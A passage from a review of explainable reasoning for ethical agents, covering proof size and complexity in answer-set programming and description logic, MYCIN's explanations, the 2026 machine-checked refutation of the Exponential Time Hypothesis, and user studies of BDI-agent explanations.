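The third question matters for ethics because it concerns trade-offs. Programmers usually express these with weak constraints, which are rules that an answer set may break for a penalty. The home might set a penalty of 5 points for delaying a vital dose and 2 for waking a resident, and the solver would look for the answer set with the lowest total. Explaining the result means justifying another absence, that of any answer set with a lower total. Eiter and colleagues suggest adding a rule that requires a lower total and then asking why the program has no answer set. But they find it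 unclear how to present the resulting contradiction to a non-expert.

Only one of the eight tools compared, DWASP, accepts weak constraints. It is a debugger that helps programmers find conflicting rules, and it does not explain why one total is lower than another. Five of the tools accept rules that let the solver choose among options, three accept rules with "or" in the head, and two accept sums and counts. A designer who wants to weigh duties against each other, as MedEthEx does, can write the program easily enough but will find almost no tools to explain its decisions.

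### How fast a derivation grows

If every conclusion rests on three others, the number of statements in the tree grows quickly with its depth, meaning the number of steps between the final conclusion and the facts:

| Depth | Statements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 4 | 121 |

If every statement above the bottom level is supported by three others, a tree of depth d contains (3^(d+1) − 1)/2 statements, or 1,093 at depth 6. Ann's tree has a depth of 2 but only six statements, because most of its branches end in facts straight away.

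Alviano and colleagues used xASP2 to explain an unexpected conclusion from a commercial program with 420 rules and 651 facts. The program should have had one answer set but had two, and the conclusion was in one of them. The explanation was a graph with 65 statements and 87 links, which took about 15 seconds to compute. It involved only 30 of the rules and 11 of the facts, which supports the argument that a person asking about one decision needs far less than the whole program. But 65 linked statements are still a lot for anyone except the programmer to follow.

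Sharing repeated steps can make a derivation much smaller. Suppose the firing-squad example is changed so that each captain waits for both shots from the previous squad. Written as a tree, the derivation of each signal contains two copies of the derivation of the signal before it, one for each rifleman. With ten squads, the tree has 4,093 statements. Writing each statement only once, with links to wherever the derivation uses it, reduces the total to 31.

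The saving is smaller for a reader than for a computer. In the heart-failure explanation, s(CASP) marks three lines as "justified above", so the reader has to remember the earlier passage or go back and find it.

### Finding the smallest proof

More systematic measurements come from description logic, the family of logics behind formal ontologies. An ontology defines the terms of a field and the relations between them, and a program called a reasoner derives further statements such as "every A is a B". Description-logic researchers call a minimal set of premises that entails a conclusion a "justification", and the steps from those premises to the conclusion a "proof". These proofs do not use default negation, so they lack one of the main difficulties of ethical derivations.

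A conclusion often has many proofs, and a tool would ideally show the smallest. In *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*, Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to determine whether a proof with at most n statements exists. When a proof may reuse earlier statements, the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time in every case. When the proof must be a tree, which repeats a statement's derivation each time the statement is used, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. These results apply to reasoners whose set of possible steps grows only polynomially with the size of the ontology.

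A proof tree repeats any part that is used twice, which makes it larger than a proof that shares those parts, but the smallest tree is easier to find. Suppose that a conclusion needs both A and B. A follows either from X, which takes three statements to establish, or from Y, which takes four, and B follows only from Y. In a tree, the computer can choose the shortest proof of A without considering B, so it uses X. The complete tree has 10 statements, against 11 if A used Y. With sharing, the proof of B already includes Y, so using Y for A as well gives 7 statements, while using X for A still gives 10. The best choice for one part of a shared proof therefore depends on the choices made elsewhere, and the number of combinations can become very large.

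Alrabbaa and colleagues then tested both methods on 1,573 conclusions from real ontologies. In every case, the smallest tree was the smallest shared proof written out in full, so the theoretical difference did not affect which proofs the methods found for these ontologies.

*Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2021) shows that minimising the depth or tree size of a proof also becomes computationally hard in more expressive logics whose set of possible steps can grow exponentially.

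Another way to shorten proofs is to hide what the reader already knows. In *Evonne*, Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2022) present a proof viewer that lets users list familiar terms and omits the proof of any statement that uses only those terms. They tested this on 2,000 conclusions from SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology, using standard vocabularies as the lists. They selected conclusions whose proofs involved at least five of the listed terms, because they expected no benefit with fewer. The proof became smaller in 770 cases, and in 91 of these it shrank to the conclusion alone. In the other 679, proofs kept an average of 68% to 93% of their original size, depending on the vocabulary.

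This would be risky for ethical rules, because someone can know every term in a statement without knowing why the robot believes it. A nurse knows what "refusal", "night" and "informed" mean, so the viewer would omit the proof that Ann's refusal was informed, including the faulty night-time rule.

### Size, depth and the hardest step

A count of statements is only one measure of difficulty. Suppose that a proof has eight premises of the form "every A is a B", "every B is a C" and so on, and each step joins two neighbouring statements into one. A reasoner can add the premises one at a time or join them in pairs, then join the pairs, and so on:

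| Measure | One at a time | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 15 | 15 |
| Depth | 7 | 3 |
| Cutwidth | 2 | 4 |

Cutwidth is the largest number of links that cross any gap between consecutive lines when the proof is listed in the order that keeps this number smallest. It indicates how many intermediate results a reader has to remember at once. Both proofs have the same size and use the same kind of step, but the first is deeper, and the reader has to keep track of more results in the second.

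*Finding Good Proofs* (2021) uses depth to represent how much of a proof a reader has to hold in memory, which would make the first of these two proofs harder to remember. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2025) uses cutwidth instead, which would make the second harder. It relates depth to a different task, in which an engineer looking for an error follows the most suspicious branch to its end. Both papers justify their measures by how people might read a proof, but neither tests its measure on readers.

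The 2025 paper compares proofs of the same 1,573 conclusions from three sets of inference rules, called ELK, Envelope and Textbook. It plots the tree sizes on a scale that runs to 135 statements. The Textbook rules can combine any two derived statements, so they tend to join results in pairs. Their proofs were shallower than those of both other sets in 1,503 cases, but their cutwidth was higher than ELK's in 1,486 cases and never lower. ELK produced smaller proofs than Envelope in 1,025 cases and than Textbook in 584. Its steps were also simpler on average in most cases, according to a score that other researchers have evaluated in user studies.

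No set of rules was best on every measure, but Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues consider ELK the better choice overall for explanations. The software returned only one proof per conclusion and seemed biased towards shallow ones, so the Textbook rules could also have produced deeper proofs than those compared.

A reader who gets stuck on one step can't follow the proof, and an average difficulty score can hide that step. The 2020 paper *Finding Small Proofs* therefore also scores the hardest step in each proof. It compares ELK with a method that uses a tool called LETHE to eliminate one term from the premises at a time. The LETHE proofs were mostly of similar size or smaller, but their hardest step scored worse than ELK's more often than it scored better. They also used 362 different kinds of inference, while ELK uses a small fixed set of rules that a reader can learn. In the extreme case,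 a proof can go from all its premises to the conclusion in one step, which makes it as short as possible but leaves the reader to do all the reasoning.

Default negation can produce similar steps. If the care robot had thirty rules for informed refusal, a justification of must_notify(ann) that gave one failed condition for each rule would have 34 statements and a depth of 2. Measured by depth, it would be as easy to follow as the original six-line version, but one step would have thirty premises, so its cutwidth would be at least thirty. A reader who checked every premise would still have to trust that the program contained no thirty-first rule.

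## Experience with rule-based systems and machine-checked proofs

A computer can calculate the size, depth and cutwidth of a derivation without anyone reading it. Some of the earliest evidence from people who had to work with derivations comes from MYCIN, a 1970s medical system that advised on infectious diseases. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes its main parts. One program questions a physician about a patient and recommends a diagnosis and treatment, a second explains what the first has done, and a third lets experts update the rules.

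### Asking MYCIN why

A physician could type WHY instead of answering one of MYCIN's questions. The computer scientist William Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article from 1983, prints a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone whose defences against infection are down. The user types WHY three times, and each reply moves one rule closer to the diagnosis:

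| Reply | What the information is for | Rule cited |
|---|---|---|
| First | Whether the patient is immunosuppressed | 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed |
| Second | Whether the patient has received corticosteroids | 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids |
| Third | Which organisms are causing the infection | 543: in bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence, corticosteroids are evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* |

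The user then answers that the patient is not a compromised host, which rules out steroids and stops Rule 543 from applying. After the consultation, HOW questions trace the reasoning in the opposite direction. When the user asks how MYCIN concluded that the patient had not received steroids, the program cites Rule 395 and the question that led to it. This shows a doctor that MYCIN inferred the point without asking about it, and the doctor can object if the patient's chart shows otherwise.

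These explanations are faithful and short, and each line is readable. They did much less for students than Clancey had expected.

### What the rules left out

MYCIN answered WHY by stating which rule needed a piece of information and what that rule would conclude. Clancey found this insufficient while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. Students also needed to know why a rule was correct and why the program took up its questions in a particular order, but the rules did not include this information.

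One rule forbids prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight because the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. This reason combines a medical fact with a value judgement, that discoloured teeth are bad enough to avoid the drug. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule when the infection might kill the child. Someone who sees only the rule cannot tell whether the drug might kill the child or only discolour her teeth.

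Some of MYCIN's certainty factors also included value judgements. According to Clancey, those in its causal rules, such as the 0.4 for *E. coli*, generally combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A reader who took 0.4 as a probability would misunderstand the rule, and asking WHY and HOW would not correct the mistake.

The order of MYCIN's questions was sometimes meaningless. The system tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it asked about alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543) only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. But the order of conditions within a rule could matter a great deal. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics. The age condition prevents a pointless question, but the rule lists it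 in the same way as the medical evidence.

When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. They had learned to go straight from the data to the conclusion. This is a problem for the claim that derivations are easy to follow because they resemble human reasoning, since a rule can closely match an expert's reasoning and still leave out what a beginner needs.

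### Longer but clearer

Clancey's remedy often made an explanation longer. One rule goes directly from a white blood count below 2.5 to three kinds of bacteria. He expanded it as follows:

```
white blood count below 2.5
→ leukopenia (too few white blood cells)
→ immunosuppression
→ compromised host
→ infection by organisms normally found in the body
→ gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae
→ E. coli, Pseudomonas or Klebsiella
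```

One step has become six, so the new version would score worse on the measures of proof size and depth. Clancey thought it explained more, because it connects the rule to students' existing general idea of infection as an attack on a body whose defences may be weak. He based this on a close study of the rules and physicians' explanations, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between students who had read the two versions would be.

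It is hard to know where such an expansion should stop. Clancey notes that the reasons behind the tetracycline rule soon lead into the theory of chemical bonding, although most people are satisfied once they hear about the drug's effect on teeth. Even a false explanation can help. Medical students learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it is still a useful way to remember the rule.

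A demonstration program applied the same approach to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a standard story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, its explanation was that alcoholic patients may breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that they are less able to resist infection. The reader still had to know that the bacterium normally lives in the mouth and throat and reaches the brain's lining through the blood.

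Clancey argues that these steps would often be a poor guide to diagnosis if they were written into the rules themselves. Doctors usually cannot observe how an organism entered the body, and they work it out only after they have identified the disease. The best rules for reaching a decision may therefore differ from the statements that best explain it, so a designer who wants good decisions and good explanations may have to write both.

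### Rules that their authors had to unravel

Clancey and Reed Letsinger later reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a system called NEOMYCIN, which stores its strategy separately from its medical facts. One of its general rules is to pursue unusual causes of a disease if there are any, and a separate classification records which causes are unusual. The program can therefore give "this is an unusual cause" as its reason for asking a question.

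The conversion took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules. Nobody had recorded the conventions for writing them, so Clancey reconstructed the program's overall design by drawing diagrams of which rules led to which. He thought a physician new to MYCIN would have great difficulty changing one rule, a table that relates five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid to four types of infection. The expert summarized that table much more simply, saying that a protein level below 40 made him think of viruses and one above 100 made him think of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis.

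Some of MYCIN's terms had also changed meaning. "Significance", for example, came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a laboratory culture. Clancey explains that this happens when rule authors attach a new condition to whichever term produces the result they want. The program can still perform correctly, but its rules become harder to understand and modify.

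The managers' rule for the care robot, which counts every refusal at night as informed, is an extreme example of the same thing. They wanted fewer calls, and the robot does not call when a refusal counts as informed. After a few more changes like this, "informed refusal" would mean little more than "refusal that does not require a call", and every explanation that used the term would mislead readers who took it in its ordinary sense.

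A written reason for each rule would help. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) describes such reasons as rationales composed after the fact, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it right. This was a change from the 1970s, when he and his colleagues had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. A note saying that the night-time rule protects residents' sleep would tell a reviewer what to argue about, but it would not justify the rule.

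### A proof that a computer had checked

MYCIN's users could not be sure that its rules were correct. A computer-checked mathematical proof leaves almost no doubt that each step follows, so we can see what difficulties remain.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof, found by its AI, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Imagine n switches and a list of m rules, each of which names three switches and a position for each. A rule is satisfied if at least one of its switches is in the named position. Can all the rules be satisfied at once? There are 2ⁿ ways to set the switches, and the hypothesis said that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs time 2^(cn). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational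 Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c.

The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference. As with the model checking of ethical agents, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released solutions to hundreds of other problems, 42% of them with complete Lean certificates. Four days after that release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

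In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, without assessing the proof itself. He found that the statement correctly expresses the result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves the main bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. OpenAI's paper does not mention this. A reader who rightly has complete confidence in the Lean certificate could still wrongly expect the algorithm to speed up real software.

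### What the proof's readers said

According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI Uses AI to Refute a Foundational Hypothesis* (Xu, 2026), Impagliazzo found the first version that OpenAI sent him completely unreadable. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT were helping OpenAI interpret the result, and the team produced a clearer rewrite before the public release. They also planned a working group to write a proof that people could read in full.

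Williams gave a more mixed assessment in a TechCrunch interview, which Syzov (2026) retells in Ukrainian in *Frontier AI Labs Say Their Models Have Refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. He thought some parts of the proof were perhaps routine, but two or three looked alien and convinced him that the whole research community should work on it together.

The original proof was hard to read, but other specialists soon produced simpler ones. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result, and praises both for aiming at simplicity instead of the best bounds. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) lists another refutation from November, by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, described as elementary in its title. Some of the simplification came from proving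 a weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. Simplifying an ethical derivation this way would be riskier, because the simpler argument might support only a weaker duty.

### Checking every step without seeing the idea

Fortnow learned the difference between checking a proof and understanding it as a graduate student in 1985. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls spending many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

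Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes a similar gap in his understanding of another OpenAI proof, which starts where his own work left off. He presumes that it is correct and thinks he might need an afternoon to check the calculations, but he would still not know why anyone would have expected the approach to work. *Even more on AI and math* describes an attempt to read an AI-generated proof of more than seven pages in the writer's own research area. The writer struggled to see the intuition or to keep all the notation in mind at once.

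A fully formal derivation can be even harder to follow because it includes steps that people normally skip. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a short proof about randomised algorithms that comes down to a single formula. A Lean version also has to prove that a computer can evaluate the formula efficiently. He had left this out of an earlier post because he thought it too obvious, but found it very complicated to formalise. The length of a machine-checked proof is therefore a poor guide to where its main idea is.

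These accounts come from experts who chose to write or speak about proofs that interested them, and people who read a proof without trouble have less reason to say so. The accounts also do not show that AI-generated proofs are harder to read than human ones. Fortnow points out that early versions of human proofs are often messy, and he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs. He also relays Noam Nisan's remark that a badly written proof can lead to better understanding because the reader has to work out the details. That may be true for a mathematician with weeks to spare, but a nurse in the middle of a shift is unlikely to have time to work them out.

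Researchers can use a result without understanding its proof. Fortnow had not verified the refutation himself when he wrote that it was safe to consider the hypothesis dead. By November, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) were already working out how to repair the many results that had assumed it. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, they proposed relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker assumption that the new algorithms do not refute. For this, they needed to know that ETH was false and how fast the new algorithms were, but not why the algorithms worked.

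People affected by an ethical decision often need more than a certificate, because they may dispute its premises.

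## Experiments on explanations from BDI agents

Researchers have tested explanations from BDI agents on people since about 2009. These explanations are far shorter than the derivations and proofs described above. Most give one to seven reasons for an action, such as fighting a fire or making pancakes. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about which reasons people want than about how well people follow a long chain of reasons.

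### Beliefs and goals

In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues describe three studies of whether people find an agent's goals or its beliefs more useful as explanations. They were interested in training simulations, where trainees need to understand why computer-controlled characters act as they do.

In the first study, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played through a simulated fire aboard a ship, then explained 12 of the characters' actions in the way they thought would help trainees most. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained one element and 26 contained two. The researchers could classify every element as a belief or a goal, though they don't claim this is the only possible classification.

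The instructors also chose the most useful of four ready-made explanations for each action. In the second study, 20 people unfamiliar with firefighting made similar choices about 16 actions of a leading firefighter. The table shows how often each group chose a belief instead of a goal or a next step:

| Type of action | Instructors | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| One of several things a goal requires, in any order | 17% | 50% |
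| A step in a fixed sequence | 28% | 34% |
| One option chosen from several | Not tested | 85% |
| Something needed only under certain conditions | Not tested | 97% |

Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices wanted beliefs because beliefs are harder to infer from context, while experts may not notice that trainees can infer the goals. The figures only partly support this. The two groups hardly differed on steps in a fixed sequence, and the navy study did not include the two types of action for which novices chose beliefs most often.

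In the third study, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions. Goals scored higher than beliefs on average for every type of action, including choices between options (3.0 against 2.4 out of 5), but no kind of explanation averaged more than 3.4 for any type of action. From these results, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues conclude in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* that the goal directly above an action in the goal tree is the most important default, but that every action seems to need at least one further element. When participants could pick reasons from the cook's goal tree, they picked 1.7 on average and often combined a belief with a goal.

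Frank Kaptein and colleagues ran two later studies on support for children with type 1 diabetes. In the first, 19 children and 19 adults chose between explanations that gave a single belief and ones that gave a single goal. Both groups preferred goals, the adults more strongly. In the second, 48 children aged 6 to 14 used a support system for about three months, and they followed its recommendations less often when it explained them. Winikoff reports that Kaptein and colleagues speculated that the explanations covered things the children already knew, which made the recommended tasks less attractive.

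### Reasons for choosing between options

None of these studies tested valuings, the preferences that Malle counts as a third kind of reason. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, surveyed 74 people about an imaginary phone assistant called SAM. The user normally walks or cycles home, but one day SAM buys a bus ticket without asking. Participants ranked five explanations, which combined up to four elements:

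- Beliefs: no bicycle was available, and there was money for the bus.
- A valuing: the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
- A desire: SAM wanted to allow the user to catch the bus.
- A link: the user needed a ticket in order to take the bus.

| Contents of the explanation | Rank |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | First |
| All four elements | Joint second |
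| Valuing only | Joint second |
| Beliefs only | Joint last |
| Beliefs and desire | Joint last |

The beliefs alone explain why SAM did not expect the user to cycle, but not why it ruled out walking. Only the valuing explains that, which may be why the three explanations that included it ranked highest. The result also counts against making explanations as short as possible, since the top-ranked explanation was longer than two of the others and the longest tied for second.

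Links seemed to make an explanation less popular, but the evidence is weak. Only one explanation included a link, and it was also the longest. Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge that its length may have made it less popular, so they don't recommend leaving links out.

SAM's valuing gave the reason for the preference, whereas the earlier example stated only a preference for kitchen coffee. The survey gives no reason to think people would welcome a valuing that only states a preference. It does support recording why an agent ranks its options as it does, which an ethical reasoner would need to do if its choice depended on putting one principle before another.

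### Surprise and context

Wang and colleagues based their algorithms for household robots on a survey of 33 volunteers from academic institutions, most of them aged 25 to 34. The survey had six scenarios, each with a picture of a kitchen, a task and a robot action that users were likely to find unexpected. Each participant responded to at least three scenarios, rating how surprising the action was, saying whether they wanted an explanation, and scoring six possible explanations for usefulness:

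| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| High-level goal only | 1.59 |
| The action only | 1.53 |

Explanations that gave the goal did very badly here, although they had beaten explanations that gave beliefs in the pancake study. One likely reason is that the users in these scenarios already knew the goal. A user who has asked the robot to load the dishwasher needs to hear about the closed door rather than the task. In the pancake study, raters were judging explanations for someone learning to cook, who might not know what a step was for.

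Wang and colleagues conclude that extra detail dilutes an explanation, but the difference in average scores was modest. An extensive list of beliefs scored half a point less than the key factors alone and was still well above the middle of the scale. They report no significance tests for these differences. Participants also saw the explanations as alternatives to compare, which is easier than finding the relevant fact in a long list when no shorter version is available.

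Surprise strongly predicted whether people wanted an explanation. Each extra point on the five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.6. If the regression used the scale as printed, the estimated chance of wanting an explanation was about 42% for someone who was not at all surprised and 89% for someone in the middle of the scale. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 responses came from only 33 people and the analysis appears to treat the responses as independent.

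These findings shaped the two algorithms, but Wang and colleagues did not test the algorithms' output on users. The survey also used only actions chosen to be unexpected, so it gives little indication of whether people would want an explanation for a mistake that looks routine.

### Full, contrastive and missing explanations

The most detailed experiment is Winikoff's test of his contrastive explanations. He recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Software generated the explanations from goal-plan trees, and a person then rewrote them in ordinary English.

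Of the 161 people who responded, 30 failed at least one of two attention checks. Another 27 gave inconsistent answers about how much they trusted the systems, which left 104 for the analysis, or about 35 in each group.

Participants read three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. After each scenario, they answered a question about trust and said whether the system had done what it should. Those who had received an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and how well they understood the system. After the third scenario for each system, participants answered a longer set of questions about trust. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios and said which they preferred.

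Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.04). The other results varied by scenario. In the table below, the number of reasons is a count of the separate statements in each explanation, and "confidence" means belief that the system had done what it should:

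| Action | Reasons (full / contrastive) | Preferred explanation | Significant differences in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking ingredients from the cupboard | 5 / 1 | Contrastive | Contrastive above full |
| Mixing by hand | 3 / 1 | Contrastive | Contrastive above full |
| Flipping a pancake with a spatula | 4 / 1 | Full | None above full |
| Flying to a charging station | 4 / 1 | Full | None above full |
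| Handing over supplies | 7 / 3 | No clear preference | No difference |
| Flying to the depot | 7 / 2 | Opinion split | No difference |

"None above full" means that people who received no explanation were more confident than people who received the full one. This happened in the spatula and charging station scenarios, the same two in which participants preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. People can therefore prefer one explanation to another even when it leaves them less confident about the system than no explanation would.

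Trust showed a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Median trust among people who received no explanation was 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone. Both medians were higher than those for full explanations and lower than those for contrastive ones. One passage of the paper appears to swap the two medians for full explanations, but the groups rank the same either way. None of the differences from the group without explanations was statistically significant.

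Contrastive explanations had little effect on how well people thought they understood the system. Winikoff found a significant difference in one of six scenarios, the one about mixing by hand (p = 0.041). This is weak evidence, because six independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 by chance about a quarter of the time. People's ratings of the explanations' quality, and of whether the level of detail was right, did not differ significantly in any scenario.

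None of the explanations in the experiment contained a valuing, although Winikoff and Sidorenko had found valuings to be the most popular kind of reason. The experiment therefore compared long lists of beliefs and goals with short ones. It doesn't show what happens when an agent has to explain that it put one consideration ahead of another.

### Did length cause the loss of confidence?

Winikoff speculates that an explanation that is too long or complex may reduce trust and confidence. *Human-agent Explainability* reports an experiment with simulated drone deliveries that gives this idea some support. Explanations made the simulation easier to understand, but too many details overwhelmed participants, so filtering the explanations was often better.

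Length alone does not explain Winikoff's results well. The two full explanations that lowered confidence gave four reasons each, while the two that gave seven did not lower it significantly. With only about 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real effect in the longer explanations, but if length alone lowered confidence, the effect should have been easiest to detect in those.

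The content of the explanations may have mattered more. In the charging-station scenario, the full explanation included the low battery and the lack of new requests but omitted the request to guide a rescuer, which the drone had already accepted. Some readers may have wondered whether the drone had forgotten the rescuer. People who received no explanation knew about the battery from the scenario description and could supply a sensible reason themselves.

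Odd content does not explain all the results either. In both supply scenarios, the drone's job was to deliver supplies, but its full explanation included a task to guide the rescuer. This looks like a mistake, yet confidence did not fall significantly. To separate the effects of length and content, researchers would need to vary the number of reasons for the same action while keeping every reason accurate and relevant.

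### What trust, preference and self-rated understanding miss

People should trust a system more only if it is trustworthy. Winikoff describes his systems as trustworthy, so he could count higher trust as a benefit. But an explanation that raised people's trust in any system, good or bad, would have done just as well in his experiment.

Suppose participants read about the care robot deciding at two in the morning not to call the nurse. A good explanation would reveal that the robot counted Ann's refusal as informed because it was night, and participants' trust should then fall sharply. A vague assurance that the robot had followed its policy on informed refusal might keep trust high, so it would score better if higher trust were the measure of success. To test whether explanations produce appropriate trust, researchers need to include faulty decisions and check whether people trust the system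 less in those cases.

Trust ratings reflect the person as well as the explanation. In Winikoff's experiment, general trust in technology correlated with trust in the pancake robot at 0.52 and with trust in the drone at 0.38. Winikoff and Sidorenko found a correlation of 0.46 for SAM. The measurements are also noisy. Winikoff excluded 27 people, about a fifth of those who had passed both attention checks, for inconsistent answers about trust.

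Which explanation people prefer depends on what they already know and what they think the explanation is for. A novice may prefer an explanation that cites a belief an expert finds obvious, and someone choosing between two texts may favour the more complete one without using the extra detail. Measuring preference is reasonable if the aim is to avoid annoying users, but it is less useful for deciding which explanation would help a nurse notice a mistake.

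Self-rated understanding can refer to the explanation or to the agent. Winikoff and Sidorenko asked people whether they understood each explanation, which is possible without understanding the agent. A participant could understand the sentence "A bicycle was not available" without knowing what SAM would do the next day. Winikoff's 2026 experiment did ask participants about their understanding of the system, but only through a single self-rating question. He adapted it from Zana Buçinca and colleagues' paper *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. A more direct test would be to ask participants whether the drone would still have flown to the charging station with a full battery, then compare their answers with what the program does.

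Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, studied the effects of explanations with a computer game in which people and BDI agents had to deliver coloured blocks in a set order as fast as possible. The players could not see one another, so they had to coordinate through messages. Explanations improved the users' experience but did not always make the team perform better.

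In another experiment, Abdulrahman and Richards tested a virtual advisor with 91 participants. The advisor encouraged students to manage stress by changing their habits. They found that explanations tailored to the user could significantly strengthen students' intentions to change. It made little difference whether the explanations cited beliefs, goals or both. Persuasion is a sensible aim for an advisor that gives good advice, but it is a poor test of transparency because misleading explanations can also persuade people.

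### Moral decisions

No published experiment appears to have had people judge or use an explanation of a moral decision made by a BDI agent or a logic program. Evaluations of ETHAN, Juno and the robot with an ethical black box used proofs, simulations and trials, none of which required users to interpret explanations.

Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. They did make people significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. Assigning accountability is morally relevant, but the explanations concerned the car's driving, not a judgement about right and wrong.

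Other researchers have used a simulated burning building, where a person works with a robot to rescue victims. In one such experiment with 40 participants, some received an explanation of the general rules for deciding who handles which task. Their trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly from those of participants who received a baseline explanation. The experiment measured reactions to the explanation, not whether people could follow an ethical argument and find a fault in it.

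Moral decisions would make the usual measures harder to interpret. When Winikoff asked whether the pancake robot had done what it should, people had little reason to disagree about the aim of making pancakes. If the care robot calls a nurse against Ann's wishes, her daughter may understand why and still answer "no" because she puts her mother's privacy first. A low score could mean either that the explanation failed or that it revealed a disagreement. Researchers would have to ask participants separately what the robot's reasons were and whether they accepted those reasons.

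The popularity of valuings may not carry over to explanations of ethical policies either. SAM's explanation cited something it believed the user cared about, getting home quickly. An ethical policy may instead reflect the priorities of the home's managers, and a resident who is told that the robot ranks safety above privacy may want to know who decided this. None of these experiments tested explanations that gave the origin of a ranking.

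The experiments also leave open whether people understand explanations that rely on default negation. Some of Winikoff's explanations contained negative reasons, such as the robot not having a mixer, but the scenario confirmed that it had none. The care robot's reason is that it has no record of anyone telling Ann the risks. A participant could find that sentence clear and still conclude that nobody had told her. A simple experiment could show people the explanation and ask whether Ann knew the risks, with "yes", "no" and "the robot cannot tell" as the possible answers.

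## Experiments on how well people follow derivations

Researchers have also tested comprehension directly, mostly between 2016 and 2022, by asking people questions about logical proofs, rule sets and small logic programs. None of these experiments concerned ethics, but their materials resembled a logic program's reasoning more closely than the short explanations from BDI agents do.

### Four studies of logical proofs

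Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, in *In the Head of the Beholder* (2022), report four studies of proofs in description logic. They illustrate the format with a short proof that there are no As:

1. Every A has an r. (Premise)
2. Every A has only rs that are both Bs and Cs. (Premise)
3. So every A has an r that is both a B and a C. (From 1 and 2)
4. Nothing is both a C and a B. (Premise)
5. So there are no As. (From 3 and 4)

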